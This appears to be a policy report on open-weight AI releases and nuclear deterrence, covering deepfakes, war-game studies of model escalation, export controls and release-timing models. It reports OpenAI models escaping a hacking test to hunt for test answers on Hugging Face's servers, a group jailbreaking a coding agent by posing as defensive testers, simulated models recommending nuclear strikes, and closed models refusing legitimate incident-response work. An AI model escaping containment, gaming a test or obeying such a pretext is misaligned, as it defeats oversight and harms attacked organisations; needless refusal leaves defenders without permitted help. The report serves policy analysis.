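| Video of a rival announcing an attack | Television, social media, aides | Satellites, radar, a denial from the rival |
| Document describing a rival's plans | Intelligence reports | Errors in names and dates, other sources |

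A forged report of an attack is easier to expose than a forged threat, because officials can check for missiles with satellites and radar, but no sensor can show what a rival's leader intends.

Exposing a forgery may not stop leaders from acting if they already believe its contents. In March 2003 the IAEA told the UN Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States invaded Iraq about two weeks later, though its case for war also rested on other claims.

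A quick denial can work well. Coda Story gives the example of a forged video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, declared the war over. He answered with a real video the same day, and his troops fought on. The forgery was crude, but even a better one would have had to compete with soldiers' orders from their commanders.

Forgeries can also make people doubt genuine messages. A leader who has seen many fakes might dismiss a real recording of a rival offering a ceasefire. Official hotlines reduce this danger. The link that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 carries written messages, so a cloned voice cannot be used to fake a message on it.

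### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had detected nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

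Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have stopped to check even if he had reported the alarm as real. But he was right to consider how likely an attack was before the alarm. Suppose that the satellites never miss an attack but raise a false alarm one night in a thousand. Suppose also that radar raises false alarms at the same rate, independently of the satellites, and misses 5 per cent of real attacks. The table shows how likely an attack would be after a satellite alarm.

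| Chance of attack before the alarm | Before radar reports | Radar sees missiles | Radar sees nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (quiet night) | 0.1% | 49% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 (severe crisis) | 91% | Over 99.9% | 34% |

If a forged video convinces leaders that a rival is about to attack, they will be more likely to believe an ordinary false alarm, even if the video has no effect on satellites or radar.

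In her Foreign Affairs essay *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Dumbacher (2025) thinks the potential for a nuclear accident is as high as it was during the Cold War. According to Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat*, her main concern is the combination of automated warning systems and convincing forgeries. She urges the United States and other nuclear powers to keep humans in control of early warning until engineers can prevent AI from detecting patterns that don't exist or being misled by false data.

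If an attack is real, waiting for more evidence can be dangerous, especially for a state whose missiles might not survive a first strike. Such a state is therefore more likely to launch in response to forged evidence of an attack.

### What false media changed in the India-Pakistan conflict

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India launched missile strikes on 7 May, and the two nuclear-armed states fought for four days. The Lowy Institute says they watched each other through a fog of "AI-generated half-truths". A doctored video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets, and several Indian news outlets repeated it. Not all the false reports required AI. Indian television channels also reported a naval attack on Karachi that never happened.

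Some of the forgeries fooled senior politicians. A few days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister told parliament that a British newspaper had praised his country's air force on its front page, but the page was fake.

However, no public evidence shows that a forgery led either side to launch a strike or prepare its nuclear weapons. Both governments had their own radar and reports from their own forces, and their military operations chiefs agreed the ceasefire by telephone. Cabinet discussions are secret, so false media may have had undisclosed effects. False media may also have made compromise harder by persuading each public that its side was winning.

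The real strikes probably created more nuclear danger than the fakes did. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) says that India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Rumours of a radiation leak then spread, but the IAEA said it knew of no leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan.

### Catalytic war and attribution

In a catalytic war, a third party provokes two other states into fighting each other. Cold War strategists worried that a country with a few nuclear weapons might use one anonymously so that the superpowers would blame each other. Today, a third party might combine a real attack with forged evidence that the target's rival ordered it.

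The Pahalgam attack shows that a provocation may need little technology. Gunmen with rifles set off a conflict between two nuclear powers, whether or not they meant to. A little-known group, the Resistance Front, claimed responsibility and then withdrew the claim, blaming hackers, but India still held Pakistan responsible. The conflict stayed far below the nuclear threshold, however, and anyone trying to provoke a nuclear war would have had to overcome the caution of both governments.

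Deterrence works poorly against a hidden provocateur. In the first section's calculation, an attacker compared its gain, G, with the chance of retaliation multiplied by the damage, D. If the victim first has to find out who attacked, striking pays if

G > i × r × D,

where i is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and r is the chance that it then retaliates. If D is a hundred times G and r is 50 per cent, a chance of identification above 2 per cent is enough to deter. For a group with little to lose, D might be only twice G. Even certain identification would then only just balance the gain.

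Identifying the source of a nuclear missile is usually easier than identifying a hacker or forger. Satellites can detect where a missile takes off, although a launch from a submarine might leave doubt about whose submarine it was. After a smuggled bomb exploded, investigators could analyse the debris for clues to where the material came from. Running an AI model on a private computer would not hide this evidence.

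### What a privately run model adds

Running a model privately makes forged media harder to trace, because there is no provider with a record of who made them. Suppose investigators have a 40 per cent chance of identifying a forger from phones, accounts and payments, and a provider's records would independently give them a 20 per cent chance. With both sources, their overall chance is

1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 52 per cent.

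Without the provider's records, it falls to 40 per cent. This might embolden a government that fears exposure but would make little difference to a group that intends to claim responsibility.

A provider's records also help investigators only if they know which company to ask and it cooperates. A state intelligence service could avoid leaving such records by using its own tools, and other forgers can already use open image and voice generators. The next open-weight language model would mainly help a forger write in several languages and run many false accounts at once.

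The number of fakes could matter in a crisis. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) warns that AI could produce so many so quickly that nobody could sort out the truth in time. A downloaded model would help someone do this because no provider could cut off their access partway through. But a flood of public fakes would overwhelm journalists sooner than it would overwhelm a radar crew, so the danger is greatest where leaders rely on public information or fear public anger.

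### Language models in simulated crises

An AI model might also mislead a leader who asks it for advice. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran 150 simulations of relations among eight invented countries. In each, one model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from disarmament to nuclear attack.

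One of the five models, Meta's Llama-2-Chat, had open weights. Nuclear attacks made up between 0.14 and 0.20 per cent of its actions, depending on the starting scenario. GPT-3.5, a closed model, had about the same rate. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, but a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm used them in about 7 per cent of its actions.

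The last result suggests that removing a model's safeguards could make it a more dangerous adviser, and anyone with the weights can try this. But the GPT-4 version had never learned to follow instructions properly, so it is a poor proxy for a capable model that has only had its refusals removed. Rivera and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept, and all five models are now obsolete.

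In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of this study with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. They cut its average escalation score by 48 per cent by making its output less random. Instructing it to think about de-escalation cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. They tested only one model, with ten runs per setting, but the effect of such a short instruction suggests that the results depend on the prompt as well as the model.

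The best-known recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three closed models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons for battlefield use. The table shows how often each model reached each level of escalation, counting a game in which a model played itself as two appearances.

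| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, which a rule simulating accidents raised to the highest. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which included surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its appearances without a deadline and in all of its appearances with one.

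The rules encouraged this behaviour, because the side that escalated further gained territory and a side that gained enough territory won. A real president would also have to think about dead citizens and the years after the war. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may behave differently.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, made the incentive even stronger. Nine models advised a country that could win immediately by destroying an opponent unable to retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40 per cent of runs in English but none in Japanese. Four other models recommended launching in at least 83 per cent of runs in every language and scenario. Two had open weights (Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2) and two were closed (GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max).

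*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the way an official might consult a model. It tested which actions eight models recommended in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. The scenarios named real countries, and each model answered every version of a question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Most of these answers recommended threats. Both models have open weights, so openness does not predict how readily a model recommends nuclear escalation.

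The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. An official who asked the same model the same question twice might get conflicting advice.

None of these studies measures how an open release affects deterrence. Their findings are relevant to any state that uses models to support nuclear decisions, whether it downloads, rents or builds them.

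### Keeping humans in control

Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States on human control. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls the agreement a valuable first step.

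AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), by the strategist Peter W. Singer, argues that no government is likely to delegate the decision to use nuclear weapons, because political leaders are confident in their own judgement and Chinese rules reserve the decision for the head of the Central Military Commission. Singer adds that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decision-making. He also says that models in Payne's study used nuclear weapons "95% of the time", but the figure is the share of games in which at least one side used them, not the share of decisions.

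Singer thinks AI could still lead humans to start a nuclear war by mistake. He expects arms races to make governments feel less secure and deception to cause miscalculation. He also warns that manoeuvrable missiles could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

Herbert Lin, a specialist in technology and security, is more worried about AI inside the nuclear system. The Bulletin quotes his warning that AI could overload analysts, shorten decision times and exploit weaknesses in people and institutions. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), he asks what it would mean to have a human "in the loop" if a president's only information came from screens driven by GPT. This is a good reply to Singer's argument about confident leaders, because a president could reject a chatbot's advice and still unknowingly rely on a chatbot's summary of the evidence.

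According to Scharre and Depp, nuclear uses of AI are a low priority at the Pentagon for now, but the department uses AI for intelligence analysis and planning, including in the war with Iran. AI summaries from this work could reach nuclear decision-makers if a conventional war escalated. The Arms Control Association says human control is necessary but not sufficient, because states haven't agreed on what it means and people under stress tend to trust machines too much.

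People make mistakes without AI too. Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, warns that mental shortcuts are especially dangerous in a crisis, when information is incomplete. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, on the psychologist Paul Slovic's website Arithmetic of Compassion, says that AI deceptions and human self-deception may make nuclear war inevitable unless states abolish the weapons. Even a small risk does add up over time, and a constant 1 per cent chance of war each year would give a 63 per cent chance within a century. But that would be true without AI, and halving the annual risk would reduce the figure to 39 per cent.

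Among nuclear states, an open release could matter most for North Korea, which is under sanctions and could use a downloaded model to assess a crisis. There is no public evidence that it has used a language model this way. But seven of the eight models that Jensen and colleagues tested chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

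## What open weights add to defence

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the people who protect computer networks and nuclear sites can download them as soon as attackers can. Supporters of open release think this helps defenders enough to justify the risk.

### The companies' letter

The letter that technology companies addressed to American policymakers on 24 July 2026 began with 25 signatories (Lichtenberg, 2026) and had 235 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

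Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable capabilities to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. It predicts that more teams will find and fix weaknesses if more can run the models. It also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because someone could break into a provider, or a model could fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. It concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but argues that prohibition is the wrong response.

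### The Hugging Face breach

Eight days before the letter, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download, disclosed a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a swarm of AI agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The attack left a log of more than 17,000 events.

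Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the log with closed models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because it involved submitting real attack commands, and the providers' filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own hardware. They say they did in hours what would usually take days, and none of the attacker's data or the credentials in the log left the company.

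On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had carried out the attack. The company had been testing their hacking ability with reduced refusals, and the models escaped the test environment to look for the test answers on Hugging Face's servers. A ban on open-weight models would not have prevented this attack, but it would have deprived Hugging Face of the model it used to investigate. The Cato Institute also cites the case in favour of open models, though it wrongly names Claude as the attacker.

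The case shows that a closed model's safeguards can obstruct legitimate defence at a bad moment, and that an open-weight model some months behind the best closed ones can be good enough for the job. It doesn't show how often this happens. The Indian Express reports that several security researchers had already complained about the guardrails on Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, claimed Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to handle. His claim is not a substitute for a test, and he made it on social media while accusing the closed developers of trying to eliminate their competition.

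Hugging Face was also an unusual victim because it had the chips and engineers to run a large model at short notice, and its business depends on open models. It estimated the time saved without comparing GLM-5.2 with a closed model that would do the same work. The company wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, concludes that barring American companies from Chinese models could weaken the companies' security in ways nobody notices until an attack is under way. He also wants benchmarks based on the experience of working security staff, which would be better evidence than anecdotes.

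### Running a model without its supplier

Many government networks have no connection to the internet. To use an open-weight model on one, staff can download the files elsewhere, check that nobody has altered them, carry them in on a drive and run them on local servers. They can then train the model further on secret documents. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a 2024 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that the Pentagon could do this without having to certify an outside developer.

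Closed models can also run on isolated networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the firms cleared for classified networks in May included OpenAI and Google, as well as Nvidia and Reflection, which offer open models. Open weights are more useful to a smaller government, which might not be able to get closed-model companies to agree to such a deployment.

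A supplier can also withdraw a closed model. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it feared that hostile users would bypass their safeguards. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company suspended both models for everyone (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A European power company that used Fable to check its software would have lost access for about two weeks because of a dispute in Washington. A downloaded model would have kept working, for attackers as well as defenders.

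CSIS makes a similar argument about maintenance. A model in a military system may need retraining as conditions change, and if its weights are open, several contractors can compete for the work. When the US Army bought a new assault aircraft, it rejected a bid $3.6 billion lower than the winning one, because the bidder did not fully meet its requirements for an open design. The winner gave the Army all the technical data needed for maintenance. CSIS calls its evidence preliminary and says the savings from open models still need to be measured.

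Open weights also let outsiders test a model without the developer's permission and examine it when it fails. The companies' comparison with open-source software is only partly right, because nobody can read and correct a trillion parameters the way a programmer can find a faulty line of code, fix it and share the fix with everyone.

### Cheaper tools and alternatives to Chinese models

The Cato Institute argues that open models are often cheaper and easier to adapt. The saving depends on how much work there is. If each of the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log took 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) to describe, a closed service charging $5 per million tokens would charge $170 to read them all once.

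17,000 × 2,000 = 34 million tokens, or $170 for one reading

Renting enough chips to run a model the size of Kimi K3 would cost about $860 a day at the prices assumed earlier, so the closed service would be cheaper if the AI agents read the log only once. If they read it ten times in a day, the closed service would cost $1,700 and the rented chips would still cost $860. Open weights therefore save the most money for organisations that monitor their networks constantly, and may save nothing for a small organisation that needs help once a year.

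Cato also warns that restricting American open models would harm the country's competitiveness, since demand for such models would remain. A security team that needed to run a model privately might then have to choose between a Chinese model and none. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, which are hidden flaws that someone can exploit later. An isolated network would stop such a model from sending secrets to its maker, but the model could still write faulty code when a request contained a particular phrase.

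This is a good reason for American developers to publish models about as capable as the Chinese ones, because attackers would gain little they could not already download. It is a much weaker reason to publish a model far ahead of the Chinese ones.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Suppose that a computer system has 20 flaws, and that an attacker gets in by finding at least one that the defender has not fixed. If the attacker has a chance a of finding each flaw, the defender has a chance f of having fixed it, and all these chances are independent, then

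chance of a break-in = 1 − (1 − a × (1 − f))^20.

The values of a and f in the table are invented.

| Situation | a | f | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has a strong model | 50% | 50% | 99.7% |
| Only the attacker has one | 99% | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| Both have one | 99% | 99% | 18% |
| Only the defender has one | 50% | 99% | 10% |
| Both have one, but the defender fixes only nine in ten of the flaws it finds | 99% | 89% | 90% |

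The third row supports the companies' letter. If both sides find almost every flaw, the defender benefits because few remain. The real result could be even better for the defender, since two copies of the same model would probably find many of the same flaws. However, the defender does better still if it has a strong model and the attacker doesn't. Closed developers hope to achieve this by vetting their users.

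OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme reduces refusals for verified defenders doing approved security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported plans to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the programme only after the breach.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has a tier that covers incident response and aims to decide on applications within two days. A company would have to apply in advance, because two days is a long wait during an attack like the one that lasted from 9 to 13 July. But Hugging Face's own advice, to have a model vetted and ready before an incident, also requires preparation. Vetted access can solve most of the refusal problem. It helps less with privacy and dependence on the provider, because Anthropic normally requires users to let it retain their data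 and may withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

The last row of the table shows why slow repairs matter. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the operators of affected systems install the patch that fixes it. Suppose half of the operators who are still exposed install it each month. If defenders get a strong closed model and a patch four months before attackers get a comparable open-weight model, about 6 per cent of operators will still be exposed when the open-weight model arrives. If both sides get the model on the same day, nearly all operators will be exposed at first. An open release can therefore be dangerous for a few months even if it helps defenders in the long run.

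In biology the delay could be much longer. In his reply to the letter, published by Anthropic, Amodei disputes that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He worries that sufficiently capable models could help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case. An open-weight model might help scientists design a vaccine, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to people. An outbreak that began with ten cases and doubled every week would pass ten million cases in 20 weeks. Amodei's objection is strong if models can give an attacker that kind of help, and he wants developers to test for this before release.

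Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent those chips out. The investment firm 1789 Capital signed the letter and backs Reflection, and Donald Trump Jr. is one of its partners, according to PYMNTS. Anthropic, which did not sign, makes its money from closed models and has filed to go public. OpenAI and Google also sell mostly closed models, so their signatures are harder to explain by self-interest, although signing a letter requires little of them.

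### Which benefits reach nuclear security

Most arguments for openness concern ordinary computing. Lower prices and competition among suppliers would help a nuclear agency about as much as a hospital. CSIS mentions that American missile-warning satellites run on systems derived from Linux, but Linux is open-source software, and its record is not evidence that an open-weight AI model would suit the same job.

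The argument about privacy applies well to IAEA safeguards. Inspectors handle confidential information about nuclear plants, and many governments would object if inspectors sent it to an American AI company. The IAEA could instead run an open-weight model on its own servers, and member states could examine the same weights. The agency would also keep the model if the US government ordered a supplier to cut off foreign users. But much safeguards work, such as sorting camera footage, may need only a small specialised model, and no model can replace access to a site that a government has closed to inspectors.

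At nuclear facilities, an open-weight model could help security staff investigate a break-in on office networks or at a supplier, much as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face. Anthropic's programme is also open to operators of critical infrastructure, so some could use a closed model instead. Repairs may be slow at a power reactor because staff may have to wait for a planned shutdown before changing important equipment.

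The benefit most relevant to deterrence is that a government can look for flaws in its own nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It can run a model on an isolated network and give it the secret code and designs of these systems, which an attacker would first have to steal. The defender could therefore find more flaws than an attacker with the same model. The United States can run such checks with closed models on its classified networks. An open-weight model is more useful to Pakistan, which would be unwise to show its command systems to a foreign company. Pakistan would still have to repair any flaws the model found, which could take years if they were in a satellite or a submarine's radio.

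## Choosing a response to a planned release

Suppose a developer has finished training a capable model and plans to publish its weights next month. Until then, the developer or a government with authority over it can test the model, limit who gets it or withhold it. After publication, they can only protect whatever the model might help someone attack.

### Testing the model without its safeguards

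Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, so a test that leaves them on is a poor guide to what the release would allow. Testers should train a copy to stop refusing, give it web search and other tools, and try to get its best performance, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the altered copy can do almost nothing that older open-weight models can't, withholding the model would barely improve security.

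Such tests are most informative about cyber attacks, because a simulated network can resemble a real one fairly closely. They are less informative about threats such as weapon design and finding submarines, because the data needed to check a model's answers are secret. A developer acting alone can't test most of what matters for deterrence, so a government worried about deterrence has to do some of the testing itself.

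Testing a capable model at full strength is also dangerous. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing such a test. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) object to reports that the models had "gone rogue", because people had switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test environment. Laboratories testing for the worst case therefore need much better containment than OpenAI had.

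A worrying test result may also have no effect on which models are released. Özcan and colleagues point out that there is no common standard for deciding which models are safe to publish, so one company can release what another has judged too dangerous. They propose tiers of access, with full release only when there is credible evidence that the developer can manage the risks. The developer would have to provide that evidence, but for nuclear risks it could hardly do so without help from government testers, whose results are mostly secret.

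### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never learned. To test this idea, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). For some of the models, they first filtered documents containing knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of the training data. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation required for training.

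The filtered models contained much less knowledge about biological threats and did no worse on unrelated subjects. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, even when researchers trained the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, or roughly 2,300 books. By this measure, filtering was more than ten times as robust as earlier methods, which try to suppress the knowledge after training. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool.

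That weakness matters a good deal for nuclear weapons because the basic science is public. A user could give the model the missing documents, and a state could add its own secret ones. The filter would work best against a user who doesn't know which documents to look for. It would do little about theft, forged invoices or satellite images, since those depend on general skills such as planning and writing. It would be hard to apply to hacking at all, because much of the material that teaches a model to repair software also teaches it to attack software.

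A strict filter would also make the model less useful to reactor engineers and IAEA inspectors, who use some of the same physics as weapon designers. A developer with a finished model would have to train it again. *Deep Ignorance* tested filtering only in biology, on models about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary physics.

### Letting defenders have it first

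A developer can give selected users the model before everyone else. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It released smaller versions first and the largest 264 days after announcing GPT-2 (Commey, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026). Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service for 11 days before publishing the weights, but attackers could use the service as well as defenders.

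A head start helps only if defenders finish their repairs before the public release and before an adversary gets an equivalent model some other way. Commey derives the probability that they do. Let d be 1 divided by the average number of years defenders need, a be 1 divided by the average number of years the adversary needs, and t be the length of the head start in years.

chance of finishing in time = d ÷ (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × t))

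The table applies this formula to a one-year head start. The second and third rows use Commey's illustrative rates, and the other two rows use invented rates.

| Case | Defenders' average time | Adversary's average wait | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching office software | 1 month | 4 months | 80% |
| Commey's standard case | 5 months | 13 months | 70% |
| Commey's slow defenders | 2 years | 3 months | 11% |
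| Replacing equipment in a nuclear command system | 5 years | 4 months | 6% |

In the last row, a longer head start would hardly help. Even with an unlimited one, the chance would be only 6.25 per cent, because the adversary would nearly always get its own model first. Early access could therefore protect a military supplier's office network but not a satellite that takes years to replace.

Someone also has to pass the findings to the people who need them. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that sorts reports of software flaws found with AI and sends them to government and critical-infrastructure defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone had repaired the flaws.

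Restricting access does not keep every attacker out. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations. The group told the model that it was doing defensive testing, and the model then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The safeguards failed, but Anthropic could not have detected the campaign if the group had used a downloaded model.

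Limiting a model to selected users mainly disadvantages the people left out. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without a leading AI company to keep open-weight models as a hedge, since the United States has shown that it can withdraw a closed model within days. If American developers restrict their models more tightly, some allies will probably rely more on Chinese ones.

### How much harm a delay avoids

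If another developer is about to publish an equivalent model, withholding this one only buys time. Let h be the expected harm that the release would add each year, and L the number of months until the equivalent appears. Withholding then avoids at most

h × L/12.

This is a third of a year's harm if L is four months and two-thirds if L is eight. Those values of L apply to a company deciding whether to publish one of the best closed models, because open-weight models trail closed ones by about four to eight months. L is zero for a company whose model only equals the best open-weight one.

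The formula assumes that harm occurs at a steady rate and that nobody uses the delay to prepare. If defenders already had the model and patched their systems as quickly as in the last section's example, a four-month delay would avoid nearly all the harm instead of a third of it. But if repairs began only when the public got the model, the delay would only postpone the harm.

The formula also understates the value of delay if the release would speed up the development of later models. Other developers can study published weights, train on the model's outputs or feel pressure to publish something better. Withholding the model might then delay a whole series of models by several months. It might also persuade other developers to hold back, and an equivalent model might then not appear for years. A single company can't count on persuading them, but a government might achieve this by negotiating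 with other governments.

A short delay in release is usually less useful against a nuclear weapons programme. If a state needs ten years to build a bomb and a model would save it one year, getting the model four months later would probably delay the bomb by no more than four months. That could still matter for a state that already has highly enriched uranium.

### Who has to wait

The simple bound assumes everyone waits the same length of time. Commey's paper drops this assumption and divides users into sophisticated adversaries (such as state agencies and organised criminals), opportunistic attackers with few resources, and the many scattered people who defend computer systems. A sophisticated adversary denied the model can steal it, copy its abilities by distillation, buy access through an intermediary or find a foreign substitute. Small defenders often can't do any of these things, so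 withholding the model may delay them longer than it delays the adversary.

The model assumes that each group's wait for an equivalent AI model is random and independent of the other group's, with the same chance of success at every moment. The chance that a group still has no equivalent after t years is then e^(−λt), where λ is 1 divided by its average wait. An immediate release would raise the group's chance of having the AI model or an equivalent by that amount. The table uses Commey's illustrative rates for the first two groups and assumes that opportunists would find no substitute on their own.

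| Group | Average wait without a release | Chance of an equivalent after a year | Increase from releasing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 13 months | 61% | 39 points |
| Scattered defenders | 17 months | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | No substitute | 0% | 100 points |

Release helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries here, but it helps opportunistic attackers most. Commey therefore doesn't conclude that developers should publish. The ranking of policies also depends on how much harm each group of attackers does, how much good defenders do, and how large a permanent loss the release might cause.

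With the standard inputs, the best of four policies is to give defenders the model about 21 months early and then publish it with safeguards. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, followed by controlled access and then release with minimal restrictions. The calculation assumes that sophisticated adversaries can strip the safeguards from published weights, but that the safeguards still deter some opportunists. Commey warns against treating the 21 months as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed.

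Which response ranks first depends on the inputs. Across the 2,048 combinations Commey tried, immediate release with safeguards ranked first in 43.6 per cent, early access for defenders in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted release in 6.8 per cent. Controlled access ranked first in 2.5 per cent of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 per cent when it was in the highest. Its overall share rose from 7.7 per cent with a narrow range of inputs to 32.3 per cent with a wide one. Commey chose the ranges and nobody has measured most of the inputs, so these percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right.

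The missing measurements are a particular problem for nuclear questions. A nuclear war would be a permanent loss, and the expected size of such a loss is an input to the decision model, so a large enough number makes controlled access the better choice. The model can't estimate how much a release raises the chance of war, which is the difficult part.

If a major power already has an equivalent model, withholding the new one leaves that power's abilities unchanged and may take a tool away from people defending against it. According to Commey, withholding can still be right in this case, but only if the harm it prevents other users from causing outweighs the help defenders lose. This case fits the version of the claim in which the attacker is a rival state, such as the United States or China.

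### What the United States has tried to control

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for AI Diffusion, which included export controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The rule did not cover models with published weights, and Just Security describes open-source AI as a notable exclusion from several policies of the period. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Companies had not yet had to comply with it.

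In June 2026, a US order issued in an unpublished letter led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips. The day after the letter, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that a second letter exempted some trusted partners, and that Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions.

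*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Weights that have not left the developer are an obvious chokepoint, because few copies exist and someone is guarding them. Chips are another, because they are physical goods made by few manufacturers. Chip controls work better against training a model than against running a finished one, which takes far fewer chips. Companies that host open-weight models could also check their customers, but a state that wanted secrecy would run the model itself.

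After Kimi K3 appeared, the debate in Washington turned to Chinese models. In July 2026 the White House was reportedly considering putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, which would cut off American access without a licence, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). Axios links possible sanctions to accusations that Chinese laboratories had copied American models by distillation. Lawfare reports a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that sanctions were "on the table".

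These measures might protect American companies from competition or from faulty Chinese code, but they would not stop North Korea from downloading a Chinese model. A ban would also be hard to define. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* gives two difficult cases, a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved and a modified version on a European server. Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but argues that all developers, including those of open-weight models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks. That seems right, and such a requirement would also cover dangerous American models, which a ban on Chinese models would not.

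Some proposals would encourage open release under certain conditions. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests letting American laboratories cooperate against security threats without breaking competition law if they agree to publish capable models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. A fixed schedule would be convenient for businesses, but it could pressure evaluators to pass a model on time.

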